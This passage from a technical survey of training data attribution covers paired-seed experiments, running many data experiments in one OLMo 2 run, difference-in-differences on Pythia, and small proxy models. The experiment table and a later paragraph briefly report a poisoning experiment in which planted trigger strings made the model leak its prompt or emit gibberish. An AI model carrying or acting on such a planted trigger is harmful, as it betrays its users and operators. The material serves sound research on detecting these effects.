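Pairing the runs can also reduce noise. For each seed, the experimenter trains one model with the example and one without it, from the same starting weights and with the same batches, and compares the two. If the paired outputs have correlation $r$ across seeds, their difference has variance $2\sigma^2(1-r)$. Pairing removes nearly all the noise when $r$ is close to 1 and none when $r$ is 0.

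Speck and Shepard's 32 GPT-2 runs show how quickly that advantage can disappear. For each seed, they trained four models, replacing one row early in training for three of them and keeping the original row for the fourth, the twin. They used a digital fingerprint of the weights to confirm that the four models were still identical just before the replacement. Two of the replacement rows were prose passages, one about Jimmie Nicol, who stood in as the Beatles' drummer in 1964, and the other about an invented Beatles pianist. Speck and Shepard chose these two passages so that they changed the batch's gradient by almost exactly the same amount.

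Learning was measured by comparing the model that had seen a prose passage with the model that had seen the other passage. Fifty steps after the replacement, the first model predicted the passage better by 0.039 nats per token for the invented pianist and 0.044 for Nicol. A difference of 0.04 nats (a unit of log-probability) means a probability about 4% higher. At the last step, the differences were +0.0095 and −0.0093 nats, with p-values of 0.25 and 0.71.

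These null results can rule out only effects large enough for the experiment to detect. Speck and Shepard calculate that eight seeds would detect an effect of 0.025 nats for the pianist passage, or 0.079 for Nicol, 80% of the time. The pianist effect would have been detectable at the end if it had kept its early size. The Nicol effect would probably have gone undetected even if it had not faded, so the evidence that the model forgot is much stronger for the pianist passage.

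Comparing a model directly with its twin would have been misleading, because replacing a row also makes the whole model drift, whatever the row contains. At the last step, a model differed from its twin by 0.052 nats on a passage it had never seen, with the same sign for all eight seeds. The gap in their training loss fell to about 0.00007 ten steps after the replacement, grew to about 0.01 by step 300 and was still about 0.0015 at the end. Prose and random characters produced nearly the same curve.

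After training, the straight-line distance between the weights of a model and its twin was 44% of the distance between two models with different seeds. The model and its twin differed much less in behaviour. Speck and Shepard blended the weights of two models in varying proportions and recorded how far the loss rose above the line joining the two models' losses. This rise, called the loss barrier, was 4.93 nats for models with different seeds and 0.15 nats for a model and its twin.

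Speck and Shepard had registered one comparison in advance, whether the two prose passages produced different barriers. The barriers differed by 0.007 (p = 0.51), less than the 0.032 the experiment could detect. Pairing the runs by seed barely reduced the noise. The difference between the two passages' barriers had a standard deviation of 0.0277 across seeds, against 0.0286 if the paired values had been independent. Speck and Shepard would therefore use further runs to test new passages instead of new seeds. They tested only one pair of passages at one point early in training, and the effect of a text introduced near the end has less time to fade.

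Li and colleagues ran a paired leave-one-out check on a much shorter task, where the runs had less time to drift apart. They trained GPT-2 small on 1,024 Wikipedia sequences in batches of eight for three passes, or 384 steps. They chose 50 sequences at random to remove before computing any scores. For each of 50 seeds, they trained one model on all the data and 50 models that each left out one of the chosen sequences, which makes $50 \times (1+50) = 2{,}550$ runs. Runs with the same seed shared their starting weights and batches, except that the batch with the missing sequence shrank from eight to seven. Because each run was so short, the whole check took about as much compute as 11 trainings on their full corpus.

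The LoRIF paper averaged the measured effects and the attribution scores over the 50 seeds, then computed the rank correlation between them across the 50 removals for each of 487 queries. LoRIF, the paper's own method, stores compressed gradients more compactly than LoGRA, so it can keep more detail. Its mean correlation was 0.397 (95% interval 0.385 to 0.408), and LoGRA's was 0.365 (0.353 to 0.377). The intervals don't overlap, but they only account for the choice of queries, and another 50 removed sequences might give a different gap. The correlations also aren't corrected for any noise that remained after 50 seeds.

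Larger removals need fewer seeds. In another experiment, Li and colleagues removed the 128 top-ranked sequences out of 232,585 and trained with three paired seeds. On ten queries, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, rose by 0.87 with LoRIF's ranking and 0.90 with LoGRA's. Both rankings clearly found influential text, but the experiment didn't show which was better.

### The average run or one particular run

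Averaging over seeds measures an example's effect on a typical training run, but someone explaining a deployed model may care about the one run that produced it. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that people apply attribution to a specific model, and that one could treat it as fixed. However, the comparison still needs a model trained without the example, and training could produce many such models. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat the effect as a random quantity with a mean and a variance.

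Sharing the seed between two runs gives a single comparison model, and MAGIC, which fixes the run, predicts the difference from that model. Speck and Shepard's results show a drawback of this single-run target over long training, because by the end much of the difference between a model and its twin was drift that did not depend on what the replaced row contained. The average over seeds is also more useful to a developer choosing data for the next model, which will have a new seed.

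Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that the average effect of removing data is too narrow a measure on its own, and propose predicting how the removal changes the whole distribution of outputs over training runs. In a small curve-fitting example, removing one data point shifted the average prediction the most, while removing another shifted it only modestly but made the predictions vary far more from run to run. A ranking by average effect would miss the second data point.

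They checked how often this matters by removing random tenths of the data from two small tasks and retraining with 50 seeds each. The subsets that most changed the average overlapped with those that most changed the variance by only 8% and 11%, about what chance would give. Each task had only 20 subsets, so the top tenth was two subsets. Of the methods they compared, only differentiating through the whole training run predicted changes in variance well. They recommend a version of the LDS that compares whole distributions.

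Mlodozeniec and colleagues also dispute the common conclusion that attribution methods can't predict leave-one-out effects. They trained a small network to predict concrete strength, using independent seeds for the models trained with and without each example. The correlation between predicted and measured effects was close to zero with single runs, but approached 0.9 with hundreds of seeds for each average.

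Nguyen and colleagues had found that no method's average scores correlated with the average leave-one-out effects. Their disagreement with Mlodozeniec and colleagues may be partly due to the number of seeds, since their 50 models came from only ten random starts. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also differentiated through training, while Nguyen and colleagues tested less compute-intensive estimates based on the gradients of trained models. Neither experiment involved a language model.

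A method can agree better with retraining results without giving better attributions. Its LDS rises when the experimenter averages over more seeds per subset, even though its attribution scores stay the same, so LDS values from papers that use different numbers of seeds aren't directly comparable. Averaging attribution scores over several models also raises the LDS, because the average predicts a typical run better, but it may describe the deployed model less well.

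Stable scores can also mislead. Nguyen and colleagues tested a method that compares only the directions of two gradients. On the digits, its scores had an average p-value of 0.003, compared with 0.33 for the measured effects. They consider such scores overconfident because the scores are much more consistent than the effects they are meant to predict.

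## Running many data experiments inside one training run

A pretraining experiment usually changes one thing in the data, trains a model, and compares it with a model trained without the change. Testing ten changes this way takes eleven runs, including the control. But a language model learns thousands of unrelated things in a single run, so an experimenter can add invented facts, exam answers and poisoned documents to the same training data and test the finished model for the effect of each. This reduces the number of runs without requiring a smaller model.

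### Ten experiments in one run

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, tried this with OLMo 2, a model family whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), publishes the data and training code. They retrained the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion weights, for 100,000 steps on 210 billion tokens. Their ten experiments changed 3.7 billion of those tokens, or 1.8%. The run took 15 days on eight H100 chips, which comes to about \$5,800 at the price used above for Olmo 3. Ten separate runs would have cost ten times as much.

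The control was AI2's own model, which started from the same weights and was trained on the same batches. AI2 had trained it for much longer, so Bordt and Pawelczyk took its checkpoint from step 90,000 and trained it for 10,000 more steps with a falling learning rate (which scales each weight update), exactly as in their own run but without the experiments.

| Experiment | Change to the training data | Tokens changed | Result |
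|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge acquisition | Paraphrases of four texts about invented entities | 26 million | The model answers 25% of questions about them |
| Mathematical reasoning | 500,000 synthetic school problems | 180 million | 99.6% correct on one-step problems, against 39.2% for the control |
| Benchmark contamination | Exam questions with their answers, 4 to 144 copies each | 106 million | Accuracy on them rises by 1 point at 4 copies and 19 at 144 |
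| Memorization patterns | Dialogues with secret tokens at the end | 246 million | Rare tokens leak most |
| Verbatim memorization | Removal of 1,000 passages that the control could recite | 1.1 billion | The model still completes 74.4% of them |
| Gaussian watermarks | Random noise on the numbers that represent tokens | 210 million | A statistical test detects the noise |
| Poisoning | Trigger strings paired with leaked prompts or gibberish | 235 million | Both triggers work |
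| Forgetting curves | Nine whole batches swapped for others | 19 million | The model learns a batch, then largely forgets it |
| News articles | Articles from a test of machine unlearning | 152 million | None reported |
| Random replacements | Other text from the same source | 1.5 billion | None reported |

To test sharing one run between teams, another research group designed the random replacements without knowing the details of the other experiments. Bordt and Pawelczyk also trained models of 179 million, 546 million and 2.7 billion weights with the same changes. Most effects were larger in larger models, and the smallest model failed to learn even the simplest school problems.

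Some experiments have a second control inside the run. For the benchmark experiment, Bordt and Pawelczyk left 10,000 questions out of the data and inserted 17,000 others at four rates. The gap in accuracy between inserted and omitted questions measures the effect of contamination. It averages over thousands of questions, and it avoids the drift between paired runs that Speck and Shepard measured, because the same model answers both groups.

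The groups of questions have to be comparable. In a variant that inserted questions only early in the run, 4 copies and 144 copies still had a significant effect at the end, but the numbers of copies in between did not. Bordt and Pawelczyk suspect that the groups differed from the start.

### Testing for interference

The design assumes that no experiment changes the result of another. Let $Y_i^{S}$ be the outcome of experiment $i$, such as the share of prompts the model leaks, in a run that contains the set $S$ of experiments. The experiments are independent if

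$$Y_i^{\{i\}} \overset{d}{=} Y_i^{\{i\}\cup T} \quad \text{for every set } T \text{ of other experiments,}$$

where $\overset{d}{=}$ means that both sides have the same probability distribution. The effect of experiment $i$ is then simply its outcome in the shared run minus its outcome in the control. Checking this condition directly for ten experiments would mean training on all 1,024 combinations.

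Bordt and Pawelczyk use a test that needs less compute and can be done before the main run. They train an AI2 checkpoint from step 100,000 for another 100 steps, replacing about 1% of the tokens with one experiment's data, and then measure the outcomes of all the experiments. Repeating this for each experiment gives a square table, with each experiment's effect on its own outcome on the diagonal and its side effects on the other outcomes everywhere else. A last row gives the outcomes when the data of all the experiments are included together.

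Because outcomes also fluctuate during ordinary training, Bordt and Pawelczyk trained for 2,000 steps without any experiment, recorded each outcome every 100 steps, and counted a side effect as real only if it exceeded the range of those fluctuations.

Among the nine experiments they could test, no side effect did. The result held for a checkpoint from step 1,000,000 and for OLMo 2 models of 7 and 13 billion weights. They could not test the verbatim experiment, which removes text, because the checkpoint had already trained on the passages and 100 steps without them would not undo that.

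Benchmarks did interfere with one another. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy raised accuracy on ARC-Challenge, another set of school science questions, by 6.2 percentage points. An experimenter who contaminated both in one run and treated them as separate experiments would attribute some of ARC-Easy's effect to ARC-Challenge's answers. The main run avoided this problem by treating seven benchmarks as one experiment. Contamination didn't visibly spill over to the omitted questions, on which the contaminated model scored 55.15% and the control 55.51%.

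A 100-step test is a weak guarantee for a run of 100,000 steps, because it would miss interactions between experiments that build up slowly or are smaller than the ordinary fluctuations. Bordt and Pawelczyk advise against combining experiments that target similar behaviour or that change a large fraction of the data. When they raised one experiment's share to 5% of the tokens, the model began to predict ordinary text slightly worse.

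Bordt and Pawelczyk didn't also run the experiments separately, which would have been the obvious check for interference between them. They compared five of the experiments with results published by other teams and found the same patterns in all five, though the sizes of the effects often differed. For instance, their model completed 74.4% of the removed passages, against about 40% in the earlier study, and contamination raised accuracy less than it had before. Differences in the models and the amount of training may explain this, but the comparison can't rule out interference that makes an effect somewhat larger or smaller.

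Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, compared a shared training run with separate ones. They inserted book passages, biographies, chats and test questions into the pretraining data of models with 1 and 8 billion weights, and chose at random whether each text appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The insertions covered three domains, which were copyright, privacy and test-set contamination. They then trained three more 1-billion-weight models, each with the insertions from only one domain. On each domain's tests, the model with all the insertions behaved like the model with only that domain's insertions.

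This is better evidence than agreement with older papers, but it concerns averages over whole domains, and in one domain the insertions affected the omitted questions that served as a control. Models trained with the insertions did worse on unseen questions from WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning about sentences, than models trained without them. Wei and colleagues could notice this only because they had also trained models with no insertions.

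Inserting a text doesn't guarantee that the model learns from it either. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) added 24,081 chunks of text to the second stage of training of a small OLMo 2 model, again with AI2's own run as the control. AI2's training program ignores the loss on chunks in which a short sequence repeats at least 32 times in a row, and this affected 43 of the inserted chunks. For two documents that appeared only once, the ignored chunk was the entire document, so the model never trained on them, but an experimenter who overlooked this would still record them as exposures.

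### Using the order of the data

Developers usually shuffle their data, so they may have run an experiment by accident. *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* (2025) analyzes the Pile, a large collection of English text that its makers split at random into training and test parts. Training repeats some sources, such as Wikipedia, up to three times. Because the split was random, comparing how well a model has memorized the two parts gives an estimate of the repetition's effect. In a model with 7 billion weights, the difference was small compared with the natural variation between sources.

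Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, also used the point in training at which each text appeared. They studied Pythia, a set of open models with 70 million to 12 billion weights, whose developers published the exact order of the training data and a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They applied difference-in-differences, a method economists use to evaluate policies that reach some groups of people and not others.

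The method compares a group of texts that the model trained on around step $g$ with validation texts that it never trained on. For each group, the experimenter averages the log-probability that the model gives the texts, once at the last checkpoint before step $g$ and once at a later checkpoint $c$. The estimated effect of training on the group is

$$\hat\tau_{g,c} = \big(\bar Y_c(g) - \bar Y_{g-1}(g)\big) - \big(\bar Y_c(\infty) - \bar Y_{g-1}(\infty)\big),$$

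where $\bar Y$ is the average log-probability and $\infty$ marks the validation texts.

Suppose the model trains on a group of texts between steps 40,000 and 41,000, and the averages, in nats per text, are as follows.

| | Step 40,000 | Step 95,000 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts in the group | −4,250 | −4,180 | +70 |
| Validation texts | −4,300 | −4,240 | +60 |

At step 95,000 the model predicts the group better than the validation texts by 60 nats. The gap was already 50 nats at step 40,000, before the model had seen any of the group's texts, because the group happened to contain easier ones. Between those steps the model improved by 70 nats on the group and by 60 on the validation texts, which it never trained on, so training on the group accounts for $70 - 60 = 10$ nats. Subtracting the earlier gap would also remove a fixed difference in difficulty like the one Bordt and Pawelczyk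 suspected between their groups of questions.

The calculation assumes parallel trends, meaning that without training on the group, the model would have improved on it as much as it did on the validation texts. Random shuffling makes this assumption plausible. It would be doubtful if a developer saved computer code for the end of training, because the model may improve on code and on ordinary prose at different rates. The method also assumes that training on a text has no effect before it happens.

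Lesci and colleagues sampled 14,300 training texts and 2,000 validation texts and measured them at 96 checkpoints. A group's effect right after the model trained on it was strongest early in the run, when the learning rate was high. Most of it then faded, and at the end of the first pass over the data only the most recent groups had a clearly detectable effect. Larger models retained more, and the smallest retained nothing measurable. The pattern over time was similar enough across model sizes that results from the 410-million-weight model predicted those of the 12-billion-weight model.

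Pythia's developers had earlier found that order made no difference to memorization. Lesci and colleagues attributed the disagreement to different measures and statistics, and *Position* (2026), which argues for studying models during training, supports the later result. Wei and colleagues' controlled experiments also support it. In six further 1-billion-weight models, they inserted their texts during only one half or one quarter of training. The final model did not memorize texts inserted only in the first quarter, but it memorized texts inserted only in the last quarter better than texts spread over the whole run.

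Training order leaves a lasting trace in a model, which can be used to test whether another model derives from it. Potts (2026) explains one such test, by Kuditipudi and colleagues (2025), in *The archai of palimpsestic memorization*. It correlates the order of the original model's training texts with the probabilities that the suspected derivative gives them, and it works even after fine-tuning. The test uses the same recency effect, but it doesn't measure how any particular text affected the model.

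### Existing documents and the LDS

Difference-in-differences describes one particular trained model, which retraining with many seeds does not, but it gives only group averages. The model trains on about a million sequences between two Pythia checkpoints, and the estimate doesn't show which of them the model memorized. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) estimates the influence of single sequences, also using Pythia's public checkpoints and without retraining. Its scores are approximate and need to be checked against retraining.

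Planned insertions have the opposite limitation. They measure effects at a realistic scale, but only for texts that the experimenter chose before training began. Measuring the effect of a forum post that was already in the data requires another run. *Rewriting History* (2025) partly avoids this for models with public checkpoints and a known data order. The experimenter edits the batches between two checkpoints, for example by deleting certain documents, and repeats only that stretch of training. For Olmo 3, repeating 1% of the run would cost about \$27,500 at the earlier estimate. However, the result describes the model only at the end of that stretch, and the difference may fade with further training.

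None of these designs can produce an LDS, because a single run gives only one output per query and an LDS needs several to rank. Inserting texts at random doesn't help, because the output reflects all the inserted texts. Bordt and Pawelczyk can separate their experiments only because each has its own outcome, and Lesci and colleagues measure how training on a text changes the prediction of that same text. But attribution scores mostly concern a text's effect on other queries, where thousands of texts contribute to the same output.

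A shared run could still expose a bad attribution method. If a trigger string makes the model leak its prompt, and a method ranks the poisoned documents no higher than ordinary web pages, the method has missed a known cause. Ranking them higher would be much weaker evidence that the method works, because the poisoned documents contain the trigger and simple text matching could find them. The invented facts in Quirke and colleagues' library have the same limitation.

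## Small models as proxies for large ones

When a model is too large to retrain, a developer can train a smaller one, called a proxy model, on the same kind of data and experiment on that. Developers usually train smaller models on fewer tokens, so the compute needed falls faster than the model's size. If the number of tokens is proportional to the number of weights, a proxy with a thirteenth of the weights takes roughly 170 (13 × 13) times less compute to train. At that ratio, the subset test for Olmo 3 32B would cost about \$4 million instead of \$690 million.

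A developer might use the proxy to learn about the data, and conclude that documents which help the proxy will also help the target model. A researcher might use it to choose an attribution method, and conclude that because EK-FAC beats TrackStar on GPT-2 small, it will also do so on a model a hundred times larger. These conclusions need separate evidence, because documents could affect both models in the same way while a method's approximations get worse with size. It is also possible that one method is the best at every size even though the influential documents change.

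### Swapping whole training corpora

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, studied how a change of training data affects language models of different sizes. Their proxies had at least 40 million weights, and their reference model, which stood in for the large target, had 760 million. They trained models on ten corpora. Six were ordinary collections, such as Wikipedia articles, books, Markdown files or a random sample of a large mixture. Data-selection methods produced the other four. Three aimed to improve results on SQuAD, a test of questions about a given passage, and one deliberately picked the most harmful examples.

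They then measured every model's loss on six test sets. For each test set, they compared the proxies' ten losses with those of the large models trained on the same corpora. They report R², the share of the variation in the large models' losses that a straight-line formula based on the proxies' losses explains. The results below are for proxies with 57 million weights, trained with 175 times less compute than the reference model.

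| Test set | What it contains | R² |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | Web pages | 0.99 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing the likeliest continuation of a description | 0.99 |
| LAMBADA | Predicting the last word of a story passage | 0.97 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia questions | 0.97 |
| The Pile | A mixture of English text | 0.89 |
| SQuAD | Questions about a passage | 0.65 |

The appendix lists a somewhat larger proxy for the same plots, with 82 million weights and 85 times less compute, so the true ratio may be about half the reported 175. The smallest proxies had about 40 million weights and took 370 times less compute. Their losses still tracked the large models' losses closely on four test sets, but less well on SQuAD and TriviaQA, although TriviaQA had shown no such problem at the reported 175 times less compute.

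On HellaSwag and on COPA, a test of everyday cause and effect, some proxies were no more accurate than random guessing, yet their losses correlated highly with the large model's. This is possible because loss is a finer measure than accuracy. A model that still picks the wrong ending may give the right one a slightly higher probability after training on one corpus than on another.

In Bordt and Pawelczyk's shared run, the 1.5-billion-parameter model learned one-step arithmetic from synthetic school problems, but the smallest model did not. A developer who used the smallest model as a proxy and measured only accuracy would have concluded that the problems were useless.

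The correlations were weaker for single questions than for whole test sets. Average losses over thousands of questions can correlate well between two models even when their losses on many of the individual questions do not. The proxy's loss on an individual question tracked the large model's loss across corpora for the great majority of HellaSwag questions, but for far fewer SQuAD questions.

The R² values also call for caution because each is based on only ten, very different corpora. A model trained only on Markdown files will predict stories badly at any size, and a few such extreme cases can produce a high R² even if the small and large models disagree about which of two similar web corpora is better, which is the kind of choice a developer usually faces. The reference model was also the largest that the team's academic budget allowed, and Olmo 3 32B has over forty times as many weights.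 Matlin and colleagues propose testing whether selection rules derived from attribution still work on corpora that weren't used to find them. They suggest doing this with testbeds such as DataDecide (Magnusson and colleagues, 2025), which is open and built for comparing training data.

### Attribution scores from a smaller model

Replacing a corpus is a far larger change than removing a document, so these results don't show that a proxy can find the documents that matter to the target. Khaddaj and colleagues tested that with image classifiers. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, at several widths, computed TRAK scores from each version, and evaluated all the scores against retrained copies of the largest network. A proxy could therefore get a high LDS only if its scores predicted how the largest network would respond to changes in its training data.

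On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, the networks had between 240,000 and 181 million weights. Scores from the largest network had an LDS of 0.21. Scores from every proxy, including those the paper describes as 1,000 times smaller, had an LDS of at least 0.19, a relative loss of at most about 10%. On CIFAR-10, the LDS fell sharply only for proxies more than 1,000 times smaller than the target.

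This is the most direct evidence that attribution scores transfer between sizes, but the large network's own scores were already poor, with an LDS of 0.21, so a smaller proxy had little accuracy to lose. Khaddaj and colleagues acknowledge that the trade-off between proxy size and quality could change with better attribution methods. They also did not measure the LDS for their language models.

*Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) includes a language model. It considers an outsider who has the training data for a target model that a company hasn't released. The outsider guesses the target's design, trains a proxy and computes TRAK scores on it. The paper evaluates these scores against 50 copies of the target, each retrained on a random subset of the training data. The proxies in the table were built without access to the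 target's outputs.

| Target | Proxy | Weights relative to target | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 (images) | Same design | 1.00 | 0.324 |
| | Deeper ResNet-9 | 2.28 | 0.277 |
| | ResNet-18 | 2.31 | 0.099 |
| | TinyResNet | 0.015 | 0.212 |
| | Plain convolutional network | 0.055 | 0.137 |
| Music Transformer, 6 layers | Same design | 1.00 | 0.458 |
| | 3 layers | 0.52 | 0.448 |
| | 9 layers | 1.49 | 0.287 |
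| GPT-2 small | Same design | 1.00 | 0.169 |
| | DistilGPT2, a compressed GPT-2 | 0.66 | 0.165 |
| | TinyStories-GPT2-3M | 0.03 | 0.104 |

For images, architecture mattered more than size. TinyResNet predicted the target better than the plain convolutional network did, with about a quarter as many weights. The deeper ResNet-9 and ResNet-18 were almost the same size, but only the deeper ResNet-9 shared the target's layout, and its LDS was nearly three times ResNet-18's. Zhang, Deng and colleagues conclude that an outsider who knows the architecture family can guess details such as the number of layers without much harm. Their music results count against this, because a proxy with three extra layers lost over a third of the LDS.

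For GPT-2, using a proxy 34 times smaller reduced the LDS by 38%, much more than the 10% drop on ImageNet. The 0.004 difference between GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 is too small to be meaningful with only 50 subsets. GPT-2 small is also tiny by current standards, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well a proxy would work for a model with billions of weights.

Distillation, which trains the proxies to imitate the target's outputs, brought their predictions closer to the target's but left the LDS about the same (0.100 against 0.104 for the smallest GPT-2 proxy). Two models can make similar predictions while their gradients on the same text differ, and TRAK uses the gradients.

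A further result weakens the case for using proxies to explain one particular model. TRAK scores computed from the original GPT-2, before it was fine-tuned on the Wikipedia text, reached an LDS of 0.182, against 0.161 for scores from the fine-tuned model. TRAK can therefore predict retraining results at this modest level without using anything the target model learned from the data. Zhang, Deng and colleagues point out that the LDS evaluates scores for a type of model and training procedure, and does not test whether they explain a specific trained model.

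### Agreement between two noisy rankings

Khaddaj and colleagues compared the attribution scores that models of 125, 350 and 760 million weights gave to the same 80 million training examples, but did not compute an LDS for language models. Each score estimated an example's effect on a whole benchmark. The rank correlation between the scores from two sizes ranged from 0.16 to 0.28 for LAMBADA and from 0.05 to 0.09 for SQuAD. Even the scores from the models of 350 and 760 million weights, which are close in size, were only weakly correlated.

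This looks like strong evidence against proxies, but the same measurement on images shows why it may not be. On CIFAR-10, the scores from a network about 1,000 times smaller than the target had a rank correlation of only 0.33 with the target's own scores, and yet they predicted the retrained target almost as well. Two sets of scores can disagree with each other and be about equally accurate. Suppose each set equals the true effects plus random errors, and the errors are independent. If the sets have correlations $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ with the true effects, then their correlation with each other is

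$$\rho_{12} = \rho_1\,\rho_2.$$

If their errors are independent, two sets of scores that each have a correlation of 0.6 with the truth will have a correlation of only 0.36 with each other. The LDS adds up the scores of thousands of examples, which cancels much of the random error.

The language-model scores were probably very noisy, because Khaddaj and colleagues averaged only three models per size, each trained on a different random subset. Comparing two separate groups of models of the same size would show how much of the disagreement comes from noise and how much from size. Without that comparison, a correlation of 0.16 could mean that data effects are very similar at both sizes or quite different.

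### Choosing data for a larger model

In a more practical test, Khaddaj and colleagues used a proxy to choose training data for their 760-million-weight model from a pool of 160 billion tokens. The selection method, DsDm, averages each training example's TRAK scores over a sample of benchmark questions and keeps the examples that should lower the loss most. The team made separate selections for SQuAD and LAMBADA with proxies of 125, 350 and 760 million weights, and trained the large model on each selection.

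All the selections did much better than a random sample of the same size. The gain held until the proxy's training compute fell to about a quarter of the reference model's, then shrank. Losses across corpora, by contrast, still correlated at a factor of 175, presumably because telling Wikipedia from Markdown is easier than ranking millions of examples within one pool.

Using the small proxy also reduced total compute by a smaller factor than training compute. Training the 125-million-weight model took 34 times less compute than training the 760-million-weight one. But the selection method must also compute a gradient for every example in the pool, which takes compute proportional to the number of weights. The team estimates that this scoring accounts for over 97% of the total for models of these sizes, so the small proxy reduced the total only about sixfold. Training a proxy many times on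 random subsets doesn't involve scoring, so the full 34-fold reduction applies there.

Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, used a proxy model to suppress toxic language, after finding that removing whole documents hardly worked. They score each token with EK-FAC, subtracting the average gradient of harmless texts from that of toxic ones so that common words don't get high scores. They select up to 2% of the tokens, favouring documents with many high-scoring ones, and include each one's immediate neighbours. Finally, they train a new model with a penalty for predicting the selected tokens.

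Scoring one billion tokens with a Llama model of about one billion weights took 145 hours on an H100. With Pythia-160M, an open model of 160 million weights, and some general speed-ups, it took 7.5 hours, about 19 times less. The speed-ups account for a factor of about 2.5. The remaining factor is close to the ratio of the models' sizes, as in the estimate by Khaddaj and colleagues.

Matlin and colleagues report that penalising the selected tokens cut toxicity four- to tenfold in models of up to one billion weights, and that the tokens chosen with the 160-million-weight proxy also worked for the larger models. They note that every model trained on the same one-billion-token sample of web text from which the proxy had selected the tokens, so the experiment doesn't show that the selection rule would work on a new corpus. It also doesn't show that the rule is better than a classifier that flags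 toxic words using little compute, once the compute for the influence scores is counted.

Toxicity is also a favourable case for transfer, because models of any size can probably recognise insults and slurs, and because Coalson and colleagues measured average toxicity over thousands of prompts. A skill that only larger models have may depend on the data in a way that a small proxy can't reproduce.

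*Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (Dang, Just and Jia, 2026) gives an example in which the best data for small models is not the best for larger ones. The researchers fine-tuned five language models, the students, on solutions to 12,000 mathematics problems. Two stronger models had written several solutions to each problem, and the researchers chose either the one the student rated most probable before training or the one it rated least probable. High-probability solutions resemble what the student would have written itself. They trained each student for five passes over the data and tested it on ten sets of exam questions, nearly all in mathematics.

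| Student model | Tests where high-probability solutions were better | Tests where low-probability solutions were better | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 billion | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 billion | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 7 billion | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| 8 billion | 1 | 9 | 0 |

A developer who ran this experiment on the two smallest models would have chosen the wrong data for the largest. When trained on unfamiliar solutions, the smaller models often copied the question or repeated themselves without reaching an answer. After one training pass, even the 8-billion-weight model did better with high-probability solutions on nine of the ten tests, so a proxy trained for less time than the target may also favor the wrong data.

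The reversal is smaller than it looks from the counts. On a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, the 1.5-billion-weight model scored 57.6% with familiar solutions and 44.4% with unfamiliar ones, while the 8-billion-weight model scored 92% and 93%. The developer's mistake would have lowered the large model's score by only a few points on most tests. Each result is also the best of 20 checkpoints, and on the smallest test one question is worth over three points. The student models came from different families, and the one with 7 billion weights was a specialised mathematics model, so the effect of size is hard to separate from that of earlier training. Dang and colleagues studied fine-tuning on a small set of solutions, so the pattern may not hold for pretraining.

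### Influential documents at different sizes

Studies of individual documents suggest that different training texts matter most to larger models than to smaller ones. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues found that the top-ranked texts tended to share words with the query for a model of 810 million weights, but to share its theme for a model of 52 billion. Using the attribution method TrackStar, Chang and colleagues found that the top-ranked texts for a factual question more often stated the fact when models had more weights and more training data.

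If these patterns are real, a developer who wants to know why a large model gave an answer shouldn't expect a small proxy to find the responsible documents. But the patterns come from attribution scores, whose accuracy may also change with model size. Grosse and colleagues checked their scores against the proximal Bregman response function, a substitute for retraining, rather than against models retrained from scratch. Chang and colleagues' trend also mixes the effects of model size and amount of training. Retraining models of two sizes without the documents that state a fact would test the trend directly, but detecting the effects of so few documents would require many seeds.

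The results on corpora and the results on documents can both be right, because a corpus contains many documents whose effects add up. Suppose the query is "What is the capital of Burkina Faso?" A geography corpus contains one page that states the answer and another that lists many countries and their capitals but omits Burkina Faso. A cookery corpus contains two recipes. The table gives invented effects of each page on the log-probability of the right answer.

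| Page | Effect on small model | Effect on large model |
|---|---|---|
| States the answer | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Lists other capitals | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| First recipe | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Second recipe | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Geography corpus, total | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Cookery corpus, total | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Replacing the cookery corpus with the geography corpus raises the log-probability by 0.6 for both models, so a comparison of corpora would show perfect agreement. But the most influential page is the list for the small model and the page with the answer for the large one. A developer who used the small model to decide whether to buy geography text would therefore make the right decision, but would look at the wrong page if they used it to find where the large model had learned the fact.

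Averaging over queries also hides disagreement between the small and large models. If the small model relies on word overlap for one question and the large model does so for another, the differences may cancel in the average loss over a benchmark. This may partly explain why Khaddaj and colleagues' proxies did worse on single SQuAD questions than on whole test sets.

So a proxy is a reasonable way to compare sources of text, especially very different ones. There is less evidence that it can choose well among the documents of one pool, although the selections for SQuAD and LAMBADA did work with a proxy of 350 million weights. There is no good evidence that a small language model can rank the documents behind one answer of a much larger one. The closest evidence comes from the image experiments, where scores were evaluated for single test images, but image classifiers may not change with size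 the way language models do.

### Whether the best method stays the best

Researchers mostly compare attribution methods on GPT-2 small, where the LDS is practical to compute. In Li and colleagues' comparison, EK-FAC had the highest LDS, 0.39. Their own method, LoRIF, reached 0.34, ahead of LoGRA and TrackStar. EK-FAC recomputes the training gradients for every batch of queries, while the other methods store a compressed gradient for each training example. Li and colleagues tested three of them with different amounts of storage, and the table gives the LDS for each, with the storage in GiB in brackets.

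| Method | Most storage | Medium | Least storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRIF | 0.34 (511) | 0.21 (17) | 0.14 (4) |
| LoGRA | 0.31 (575) | 0.21 (144) | 0.14 (36) |
| TrackStar | 0.26 (575) | 0.18 (144) | 0.13 (36) |

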